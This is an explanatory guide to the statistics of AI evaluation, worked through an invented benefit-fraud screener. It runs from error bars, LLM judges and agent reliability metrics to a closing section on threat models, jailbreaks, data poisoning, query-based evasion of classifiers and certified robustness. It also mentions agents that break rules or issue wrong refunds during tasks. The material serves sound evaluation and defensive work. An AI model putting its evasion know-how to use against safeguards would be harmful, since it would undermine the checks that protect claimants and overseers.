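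Most language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to get steadier scores unless the deployed system will also run at the lower setting. In one of his examples, on true-or-false questions, a model is right 2 times in 3 on average at normal temperature. At zero temperature it always gives its likelier answer, and its average score rises to 3 in 4. The steadier score therefore describes a different system. Some variation may also remain, because a provider's hardware can process the same request slightly differently each time.

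### From a score to an interval

The *standard error* measures how much a score would typically vary if one repeated the test with new cases. For a share p of n unrelated cases, it is

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

For the screener, p is 0.9 and n is 500, which gives a standard error of 1.34 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95 percent margin of 2.6 points either way, so the agency would report 90 percent with an interval from 87.4 to 92.6. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain the true sensitivity.

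The formula can also help choose the number of cases in advance. A margin of 2 points requires about 860 cases, and a margin of 1 point requires four times as many, about 3,460.

All this assumes that the cases are unrelated. Suppose instead that the 500 frauds came from 100 criminal rings, each of which filed five claims from the same template. If the screener catches one claim from a ring, it will probably catch the others, so the fifth claim adds less information than the first. Statisticians express the resemblance as a correlation between 0 (a ring's other claims are no more alike than strangers') and 1 (the screener catches all five or none). For groups of equal size m and correlation ρ, one multiplies the margin by

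√[1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With groups of five claims and a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error grows by a factor of √2.2, or about 1.48, from 2.6 to 3.9 percentage points. The 500 claims then give an estimate about as precise as 227 unrelated claims would.

Real benchmarks often have this structure. Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated standard errors with and without the adjustment for some of the company's models. The adjusted standard error was 3.05 times the unadjusted one on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into many languages, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H. A tester can't tell how much the adjustment matters for a benchmark without calculating it.

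The introduction to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, criticizes the field for reporting scores without error bars, although every routine in the library is decades old. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's 2026 finding that standard errors from typical testing pipelines were 40 to 60 percent too small. If that applied to the screener, a reported margin of 2.6 points should be between 4.4 and 6.6.

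Even a correct interval leaves out systematic error, such as error from mislabelled claims or an archive that lacks the frauds nobody caught. For this reason, NIST asks testers in its draft to qualify their claims. The agency could write that the April version, run once per claim, caught 90 percent of 500 confirmed frauds from 100 rings, with a 95 percent interval of 86 to 94, but not that the screener "detects 90 percent of fraud".

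### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

The 90 percent could be an estimate of either *benchmark accuracy*, the performance on one fixed set of questions, or *generalized accuracy*, the expected performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a finished NIST publication also known as AI 800-3, makes this distinction.

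Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the model may answer the same question differently next time. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because a different sample of questions might have been easier or harder, so its interval has to be wider.

To illustrate the difference without the rings, suppose that the screener always flags 400 of the 500 frauds and has a 50 percent chance of flagging each of the other 100. Its expected score is still 90 percent. The table gives the 95 percent margins, in percentage points, if the agency runs every claim once, ten times, or so often that randomness in the answers averages out.

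| Runs per claim | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 2.0 | ± 2.6 |
| 10 | ± 0.6 | ± 1.9 |
| Very many | ± 0.0 | ± 1.8 |

Running the model repeatedly on the same claims can measure its score on those claims as precisely as needed. But the agency wants to know how the model will do on next year's claims, and repeated runs improve that estimate much less. After ten runs, further runs add almost nothing, and only testing more claims will improve the estimate.

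The ± 2.6 in the first row matches the simple formula's result. The simple formula therefore suits generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy. NIST found the same with real models. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, adds that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A supplier could truthfully say that its model beat a rival on a named test, even though a buyer would have no good reason to expect it to win on similar questions.

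"Generalized" here covers only questions like those in the test. A test of English-language payslips does not show how accurate a model is on payslips in Spanish, even with a wider interval.

### Mixed models, step by step

Averaging treats every question alike. When many models answer the same questions, there is more to learn from the results, because some questions defeat nearly every model and others defeat none. A *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM) uses that pattern. It is a statistical model of the test results and has nothing to do with language models, though the shared word is confusing. A simple version works like this:

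1. The tester records every answer separately as right or wrong, with the language model and the question it belongs to.
2. The chance of a right answer can't go above 100 percent, which makes it awkward to add things to. The tester therefore works with its *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For 90 percent, that is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 2.2.
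3. The GLMM sets these log-odds equal to the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty. An invented model with ability 2.2 has a 90 percent chance on a question of average difficulty, which counts as 0. On a question of difficulty 1 its chance is 77 percent, and on one of difficulty −1 it is 96 percent.
4. The tester assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve, as if someone had drawn the questions at random from a large pool.
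5. Software searches for the abilities, and the width of the bell curve, that make the recorded answers most probable. It estimates each question's difficulty at the same time.
6. To get generalized accuracy, the tester averages the chance of a right answer over the whole bell curve. With a width (standard deviation) of 1, the invented model comes out at about 87 percent, because hard questions lower its chances by more than easy ones raise them.

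The method is called "mixed" because it combines *fixed effects* and *random effects*. Here, the fixed effects are the abilities of the particular models under test, and the random effects are the difficulties of questions that represent a larger pool. Other fields have long used this method. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, an article on weapons testing, describes a version in which the random effects are differences between test days, so that the results apply beyond the days of the trial. For the screener, the random effects could be differences between fraud rings or between local offices.

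These assumptions let the tester get more precision from the same data. Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a test in many languages). The GLMM's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from averaging, and in many cases its intervals were narrower. But the assumptions can be wrong. Difficulties may not follow a bell curve, and a question that is hard for one model may be easy for another, which the simple version above does not allow for. NIST says a GLMM needs more assumptions than averaging but gives testers some ways to check them. An agency without a statistician would probably be better off with the simple formula, corrected for groups.

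GPQA-Diamond's question writers labelled each question by level, from hard undergraduate to expert, but the median estimated difficulty for the 22 models was almost the same at each level. Chemistry questions were clearly harder for the models than physics or biology questions. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions difficult, or that the level labels may be wrong even for people. In either case, the agency should not assume that a screener which handles claims marked "complex" will manage those marked "simple".

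The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models scored about 83 percent on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one on simple tables of data and one on whether logical arguments are valid. Their results on any one question were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, but some table questions were much harder than others. If the screener's errors were like those on the table task, the agency might be able to work out which claims it fails on and send those claims to an examiner.

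### Comparing two systems

When a developer calls a new model "safer than its predecessor", the developer means that the model scored better on tests someone built, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges. The agency will hear this claim every few months, whenever its supplier updates the screener.

Suppose the old version catches 450 of the 500 frauds and the new one catches 465, an improvement of 3 percentage points. Treating these as two separate tests, one would combine the standard errors:

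standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

This gives a margin of 3.5 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from −0.5 to +6.5 points, and the new version might be slightly worse.

But both versions were tested on the same claims, and on most of them both were right or both were wrong. Those claims don't help show which version is better. Suppose the new version caught 25 frauds that the old one missed, and missed 10 that the old one caught. A *paired* comparison scores each claim +1, −1 or 0 and uses the standard error of those scores. The margin falls to 2.3 points and the interval runs from 0.7 to 5.3, so the improvement is probably real. The agency gets this extra precision without testing more claims, provided the supplier shares the results for each claim and not just two percentages.

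Miller illustrates this with two fictional models. The first leads by about 3 points on two of three tests and trails by 2.5 points on the third, which has 5,000 questions. Although the first model looks like the better choice, a paired analysis shows that only the difference on the third test is larger than chance would explain. Bean and colleagues also recommend using statistical methods to compare models and analyzing the errors themselves. The 10 frauds that the old version caught and the new one misses should be examined individually, in case they all come from one ring.

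### Errors too rare to see

Some errors are so serious that the agency would tolerate almost none. Suppose the screener might print another claimant's bank details in its reasons for flagging someone. The agency runs 1,000 ordinary claims and this never happens. The formula for the standard error does not work when there are no errors to count. It gives exactly zero, which wrongly implies that the agency is certain.

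Instead, one can ask how high the true error rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If the rate is r, the chance of n cases in a row without an error is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for r gives the upper limit at 95 percent confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3 ÷ n

For 1,000 cases without an error, the limit is about 0.3 percent. The agency handles 100,000 claims a year, so it could still have up to 300 such leaks a year. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error, and even a rate that low would allow up to ten leaks a year. If one error turns up, the agency needs about 47,000 cases in total to support the same claim.

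These numbers hold only if the cases are unrelated and resemble real use, and if the check catches every error. If reviewers would catch only half of the leaks, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent after 1,000 cases with no leaks found. The numbers also don't apply to errors that someone is trying to cause, because an attacker doesn't pick claims at random.

If a law required a failure rate below one in a million, verifying it would take about 3 million test cases with no failures, which no agency is likely to have. Regulators who want that much assurance will need other evidence. For example, the system could include a separate filter that removes anything resembling an account number, and testers could examine that filter on its own.

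### When a language model does the grading

Nobody can read 30,000 paragraphs of reasons carefully, so testers often use a second language model as a *judge*. The judge also makes mistakes, so if the agency simply reports the share of answers the judge passes, that figure reflects the judge's errors as well as the screener's.

To separate them, people first grade a random sample of answers that the judge has also graded. The sample gives the judge's own sensitivity (the share of good answers it passes) and specificity (the share of bad answers it rejects). The judge passes two sorts of answers, good ones that it recognises and bad ones that slip through. If A is the true share of good answers, then

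share passed = sensitivity × A + (1 − specificity) × (1 − A)

Solving for A gives the correction:

A = (share passed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge grades 2,000 of the screener's paragraphs and passes 84 percent. People grade another 200 and find that the judge passes 95 percent of the good ones but rejects only 60 percent of the bad ones. The corrected share of good paragraphs is (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60 − 1), or 80 percent.

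The correction removes a bias of 4 points, but it adds uncertainty, because 200 human grades do not fix the judge's error rates exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls for a confidence interval that reflects both samples. If 40 of the 200 paragraphs were bad, the margin here is about 8 points. Ignoring the judge's errors would have given a margin of 1.6 points around the wrong number. The 200 human grades alone would have given a margin of about 5.5 points, so on this calculation the agency would have done better without the judge. A judge that was right 95 percent of the time on both good and bad answers would have reduced the margin to about 4 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method for estimating the failure rate from both sets of grades, so that the direct evidence in the human grades isn't wasted.

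The judge's error rates may also differ between systems. Suppose the supplier's next version writes more fluently but produces just as many bad paragraphs, and the judge now rejects only 50 percent of them. The share passed rises to 86 percent. If the agency applies the old correction, it will report that quality rose from 80 to nearly 84 percent, although quality has not changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that testers must justify using one set of error rates for several models, and warns that even a modest remaining bias can make the worse of two close models appear better.

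For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a system's failure rate is below the maximum allowed for approval, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark for the judge's estimated error rates to limit the risk of approving a system that should fail. False alarms are still a problem when the maximum is very low. A judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless paragraphs would flag about 300 in a run of 30,000, and a person would have to read them all to establish that none was a real leak.

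The human graders can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the judge's "sensitivity" and "specificity" then measure only how far it agrees with the graders. Testers can correct for this too if they know how often the graders err, and if the graders and the judge make mistakes independently. The second condition is doubtful for the screener, because a confident, well-written paragraph may mislead both an examiner and a language model.

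## Measuring consistency, tolerance of ordinary changes and stated confidence

An accuracy figure is an average, so two very different systems can have the same one. Suppose two screeners each get 80 percent of difficult claims right. The steady one fails on the same fifth of the claims every time, perhaps because it can't read handwritten payslips. The erratic one has a one in five chance of failing on any claim each time it runs. If a tester picks a claim at random and runs it five times, the steady screener has an 80 percent chance of getting all five right, while the erratic one has a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵).

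Princeton University argued in its comment to NIST that failures on a fixed set of tasks are easier to work around than erratic ones, but majority voting can reduce erratic failures. If the agency ran the erratic screener five times on each claim and took the majority answer, it would be right 94 percent of the time, provided that failures were independent across runs. Voting would leave the steady screener at 80 percent, and its mistakes might fall on the same claimants year after year. Voting is harder with a system that takes actions during each run, such as an agent that issues refunds, because a bad run may send money before the runs can be compared.

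*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) proposes twelve measures that go beyond average accuracy. It groups them under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

### Consistency

To measure *outcome consistency*, a tester runs every task several times and works out p, the share of runs that succeed, for each task. The score is an average over all the tasks:

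outcome consistency = mean of (2p − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the model succeeds half the time. The steady screener scores 1 and the erratic one scores 0.36.

The square is a rescaled measure of how often two runs on the same claim agree. Two runs of the erratic screener agree 68 percent of the time, and doubling 0.68 and subtracting 1 gives 0.36. The same relation holds for any p, so an agency can estimate outcome consistency from only two runs per claim by counting how often they agree.

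The formula overstates consistency when p is calculated from only a few runs. With five runs per claim, the erratic screener would score about 0.49 on average, and a coin toss would score 0.20 instead of 0. The researchers explain on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where they publish their scores, that they meant to describe the runs they observed, not to estimate a long-run rate. The preprint's formula erred in the opposite direction, giving 0 to every task on which the runs were not unanimous, until four readers pointed out the mistake. Outcome-consistency scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

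A high score is no guarantee of being right, as MiDAS's fixed rules showed.

The other measures in this group compare how an agent works from run to run. One counts how many actions a tester would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one run's sequence into another's, and divides that number by the length of the longer sequence. Another tracks how much the time and cost of the runs vary.

### Faults and rewording

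Robustness here means coping with ordinary changes. Rabanser and colleagues run the tasks normally, run them again under changed conditions, and compare:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ accuracy under normal conditions, up to a maximum of 1

To test rewording, they had a language model write five versions of each task as a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations, typos and missing capitals but the same meaning. To test faults, they used a program that intercepted the agent's calls to its tools and, 20 percent of the time, simulated a problem such as a timeout or a server error. They also changed formats, such as database field names and how dates were written. The invented screener could encounter all three kinds of change if a claimant wrote "laid off 3 wks ago", a wage database stopped responding, and an employer switched payroll software.

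On the tracker, 12 of the 15 agents scored 0.95 or more for handling faults, while scores for handling rewording ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope better with technical failures than with paraphrases. The fault test may have been mild, because the program in the published pseudocode retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of success, so only about 2 percent of all calls would reach the agent as failures.

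A ratio of averages can also hide changes in individual results. If rewording turned 50 right answers into wrong ones and 50 wrong answers into right ones, the score would still be a perfect 1. The agency should count how many claims get a different result when reworded, because each claimant's result depends on only one version.

### Stated confidence

The invented screener gives a confidence score with every decision. To be useful, the scores should match how often the screener is right (*calibration*) and be higher when it is right than when it is wrong (*discrimination*).

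To score calibration, a tester sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence. Princeton University's *Methodology* uses ten bands. For each band, the tester finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The tester then averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers, and subtracts the average from 1. The score for discrimination is the AUC, the measure used in the sepsis studies. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

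The *Brier score* combines the two properties. In the version that Rabanser and colleagues use, the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = 1 − mean of (confidence − outcome)²

The table compares two more invented screeners, each right on 80 percent of its claims.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent on every claim | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
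| 95 percent when right, 91 percent when wrong | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The Brier scores are almost equal, but the overconfident screener would be far more useful to the agency. If the agency sent every claim with a stated confidence below 93 percent to an examiner, it would catch every mistake. The perfectly calibrated screener's stated confidence doesn't help the agency choose which claims to check. Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier score in their overall predictability score, though they publish calibration and discrimination separately.

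The confidence figures come from asking each agent, after it finished a task, to rate its chance of being correct from 0 to 100. More sophisticated methods exist, but many need access to a model's internal workings, which ordinary customers don't have.

### How bad the failures are

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, for how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm that could do. A language model acting as judge reads the record of each task, looks for violations such as refunding the wrong amount, and rates them. Each task with a violation gets the weight of its worst one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Then

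safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight in those tasks)

They keep this score out of the overall reliability figure because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent would still look excellent. They recommend treating any deterioration in safety as a breach of a separate, hard limit.

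The safety score has a similar weakness, because the agent with the catastrophes and an agent that commits minor violations in 4 percent of its tasks both score 0.99. The weights also don't match the judge's instructions, which class the exposure of personal information as "high" severity (6 to 8 out of 10). The conversion to weights treats that range as medium, so a leak of a claimant's bank details could count as only half as bad as the worst failure. An agency would do better to set its own weights and read every serious case.

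### What happened with 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model worked as an agent on 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

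Over those two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87.

That contrast is partly a product of the scale, since the least accurate agent already scores 0.69. More accurate agents did tend to be more reliable, with a correlation of about 0.92 across the tracker's 15 rows. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the Brier score rises with accuracy even if an agent gets no better at recognizing its own limits. An agent that always states 90 percent confidence scores 0.43 if it is right 30 percent of the time, and 0.83 if it is right 80 percent of the time.

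The individual measures are better evidence that some aspects of reliability have lagged. The most accurate agent had a discrimination score of 0.54, so its stated confidence was almost useless for finding its mistakes. Its outcome consistency was 0.85, only slightly higher than the 0.80 of the least accurate agent, whose consistency came mostly from failing the same tasks repeatedly. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

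The τ-bench results come from very few tasks, so their standard errors are large. Other researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks. Accuracy generally rose, and of the reliability measures, predictability improved most, especially calibration. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. For example, if an agent is right 90 percent of the time and states 90 percent confidence, but a tenth of the keys would mark any answer wrong, its measured accuracy is 81 percent and it appears overconfident by 9 points.

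Consistency did not reliably improve on the corrected tasks. That makes sense, because a correct answer that the key marks wrong on every run still counts as consistent. The invented agency should expect the same distortion if its archive contains fraud findings like Michigan's. It could blame the screener for overconfidence when its own records were wrong.

### Newer models on easy questions

Newer models have replaced those that Rabanser and colleagues tested. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and several versions of Gemini 4. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, without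 tools.

The strictest measure is the chance that a model answers correctly in all of 16 runs, four on each of the four variants. The researchers estimate it from six runs of each variant. If all six are right, any four of them will be right. If five are right, the chance that four runs chosen at random are all right is one in three. With four right it is one in 15, and with fewer it is zero. Multiplying the chances for the four variants gives the score for the family.

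The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 86 percent on the strict 16-answer measure. Differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the 16-answer measure.

A model's score is bound to be lower when one mistake in 16 tries counts as failure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8 percent would have given it a 70 percent chance of answering a question correctly all 16 times. It scored 92.4 percent because it mostly failed the same questions every time. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions on which its answers varied.

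These scores are not everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development. The questions are also only relatively easy. People answered one version of each question, once rather than 16 times and without tools, and were right 90.8 percent of the time, which is below the best models.

Consistent correctness can still improve quickly. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the strict score rose from 49.7 to 73.7 percent, while single-try accuracy rose from 85.7 to 93.4 percent. The slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues found may therefore not describe models from late 2026. But the two sets of results don't contradict each other, because consistent failure also raises scores on their measures, which cover long tasks with tools.

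Errors in visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, which matters for the invented screener because it has to read photographs of documents. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. For Gemini 4 Carbon, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised the strict score from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision. The agency should test photographed payslips separately and shouldn't assume that a more expensive setting will fix errors in reading them.

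### Choosing weights and paying for extra runs

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency is itself an average of three parts, so whether an agent gets the same result twice makes up one ninth of the total. Whether it uses a steady amount of time and money counts just as much, though a claimant would surely weight the two differently.

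Some variation is harmless or even useful. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be worse if it produced the same ideas every time. The screener could look up wages before or after reading a letter, and word its reasons differently, without harming anyone, but flagging one of two identical claims and clearing the other would be hard to defend. The researchers accept that users may change the weights or leave measures out.

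The overall reliability score is also a poor guide to whether a system is useful. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent with 25.7 percent accuracy and one with 76.2 percent both have a reliability of 0.82. An agency should set separate minimums for accuracy and for the few reliability measures that matter for its use.

Measuring all this takes many runs. The first version of the Princeton study, with 14 models, used over 500 benchmark runs, or about 18 passes through each benchmark per model. Eighteen passes through the invented agency's 500 confirmed frauds would mean 9,000 single-case runs. For the flags, the extra cost is mostly computing, because every run uses the same confirmed findings. The cost is much higher if people have to grade each paragraph of reasons.

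Measuring consistency takes at least two runs per claim. Two are enough for a rough overall figure, but even five will often miss rare failures on a particular claim. If the screener fails on a claim 1 time in 20, all five runs will succeed 77 percent of the time.

### Ordinary variation and attack

All these tests measure how a system behaves when nobody is trying to make it fail. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their study, and Princeton University says in a separate response on agent security that agents fail "even without adversaries".

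Good results on ordinary variation are weak evidence that a model resists hostile inputs. Suppose that one rewording in 1,000 makes the invented screener clear a fraudulent claim it would otherwise flag. This would barely affect its score on a test of typical rewordings. But a fraudster who could try 1,000 random rewordings and see the results would have a 63 percent chance of finding one that works, and could then reuse it.

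Inconsistency can help a fraudster who doesn't change the claim itself. If the screener catches a particular false claim 80 percent of the time, and the fraudster submits it five times under different names, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one copy will get through.

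## Defining the attacker and calculating the attack success rate

A test result means little until the tester has said which attacker it describes. A *threat model* does this by stating what the attacker wants, what they know about the system, what they can change and how much they can spend. For example, a fraudster who can file a thousand versions of a claim and see which ones the screener clears is a much bigger problem than one who files a single claim and waits for a decision.

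### The threat model

Much of the vocabulary comes from NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong answers, extract private information, or put a generative model to a use its owner has forbidden. People trying to cheat the screener would mostly want it to give wrong answers by clearing false claims. Most published tests of language models instead concern forbidden uses, where the attack is a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get round the model's restrictions.

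A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing beyond what ordinary use reveals, and a *gray-box* attacker falls somewhere in between. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but testers assume them to measure the worst case. Keeping a model's details secret gives only limited protection, because an attack developed on one model often works on another. If the agency's supplier built the screener on a widely sold language model, the agency should assume that a serious fraudster can buy access to the same model and practise on it.

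Access covers what the attacker can change and what they can see. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). That many queries are easy to make if anyone can use the classifier freely. But a claimant never sees the screener's confidence score, and learns of a flag only when an examiner calls. Making a thousand queries would also mean filing a thousand claims, 1 percent of the agency's yearly total, which somebody would probably notice.

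The agency could write down two attackers, both invented here:

| | Single claimant | Organised ring |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get one false claim cleared | Get as many cleared as possible |
| Knowledge | What the form and letters reveal | The same, plus practice on the underlying model |
| Can change | Their own form and documents | The same, plus wage reports from employers the ring has registered |
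| Can spend | One claim | 200 claims under stolen names |

A screener might stop nearly all of the claimants who act alone and still fail against the ring, because it relies on checking the claimant's story against the employer's wage report.

Attackers can also interfere while a developer is training the model, by planting or altering training data or by tampering with the model itself. NIST calls this *poisoning*. If the supplier trained each new version on claims the agency had cleared, a ring could file claims to influence the next version. Detecting poisoning means checking where data and models came from, rather than testing inputs. The rest of this section covers attacks on the inputs of a finished system.

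Such attacks have already targeted unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that several state workforce agencies used. People tried disguises, deepfakes and pictures of others. The figure includes only attempts that the company noticed, so it doesn't give a success rate. In another case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent sites had been unsure about, and found 100 that someone had altered to deceive it. The attackers had used simple image edits rather than the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature, so a threat model limited to sophisticated attackers would have excluded them.

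### Accuracy under small changes

For classifiers of images, researchers can define resistance to attack exactly. Suppose a separate component of the screener sorts photographed documents into payslips, letters and identity cards. Its accuracy under a *bounded perturbation* (a change of limited size) is

accuracy at radius r = share of test images that it labels correctly, and would still label correctly after any change of size r or less

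The size of a change to an image is usually measured by its *L2 norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

Nobody can try every possible change, so testers run an attack and count the images that the component still labels correctly. If the component labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and the attack finds a harmful change for 300 of those, accuracy at that radius is at most 60 percent. A stronger attack might lower that limit. Researchers proposed many defences based on figures like this, and stronger attacks later broke them.

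A *certificate* approaches the same quantity from below, by proving that no change within the radius can alter the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the best-known method for large image classifiers:

1. Add random noise to every pixel. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation s.
2. Let the classifier label the noisy copy, and repeat this many times with fresh noise.
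3. Give the most common label as the answer.
4. Take pA, the share of noisy copies that got the most common label, and pB, the share that got the runner-up, and calculate the certified radius:

R = (s ÷ 2) × [z(pA) − z(pB)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. If s is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, then R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

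It is easiest to see why the formula works with only two labels. When an attacker shifts the image by a distance d, all the noisy copies shift with it. The worst case for the defender is a classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the shift. Even then, the share of copies that keep the original label is at least N(z(pA) − d ÷ s), where N turns a point on the bell curve back into a share. With the numbers above, a shift of 0.3 leaves at least 75 percent of the copies with the original label. A shift of 0.64 could leave only 50 percent, so the other label can take over. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula is tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

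Testers have to estimate the two shares by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, a cautious tester would put pA at about 0.88 and the radius at about 0.6. If all 1,000 agree, the 95 percent lower limit for pA is 0.997 and the radius is 1.37. If all of 10,000 copies agreed, the radius would rise only to about 1.7.

Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker can change one pixel value by 163 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or 100 values by 16 steps each. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value changes by less than half a step.

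The 2019 results, on a collection of photographs called ImageNet, show what the guarantee cost at the time.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 percent | 67 percent |
| 1.0 | 37 percent | 57 percent |
| 2.0 | 19 percent | 57 percent |
| 3.0 | 12 percent | 44 percent |

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, so ordinary accuracy falls.

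The certificate covers the smoothed classifier (the one that takes the vote), one image at a time, and only for changes within the radius. It guarantees only that the label will stay the same, so the label may still be wrong. It doesn't cover a photograph of the payslip from another angle, because that changes almost every pixel by a lot. For some tasks, the label should change even within the radius. A radius of 3 allows ten pixels to change by about 240 steps each, perhaps enough to turn a 3 into an 8 in small print, and a component that reads wages off a payslip should read the new digit.

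### Why the guarantee does not carry over to free text

Vassilev and colleagues identify two main difficulties in extending attacks on images to language. Words are discrete, so an attacker can't add a little noise to a word as they can to a pixel. The altered text also has to keep its meaning, and counting the changed words doesn't show whether it has. "I did not work that week" and "I did work that week" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while a translation into Spanish may change every word without changing any facts.

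Smoothing also counts votes among a fixed list of labels, but a language model's answer can be any string of words. The screener's flag is either yes or no, so someone could certify it against a limited set of edits, such as swaps between listed synonyms, but a fraudster could make edits outside that set.

Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that if a language model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompts will trigger it. They still think testing is worthwhile, because blocking the easy attacks can make success take too much effort for many attackers. Such testing measures the attack success rate under stated conditions but does not prove that the model is secure.

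### What an attack success rate estimates

Testers calculate the *attack success rate* by dividing the number of attacks that worked by the number they tried. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often compare these rates when the comparison is meaningless.

In their account, an observed attack success rate estimates an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival among future patients. Testers define that probability by choosing what counts as success, the distribution of goals that attackers are assumed to have, and conditions such as what attackers know and how many attempts they get. Testers also choose how to combine the attempts at each goal into one result. Despite its name, the rate is usually the share of goals that attackers achieved, not the share of attacks that worked.

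Two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients were in the trial. *Measurement validity* requires that each observed rate be a sound measurement of its own probability. Confidence intervals don't show that either condition is met, because they account only for random sampling variation.

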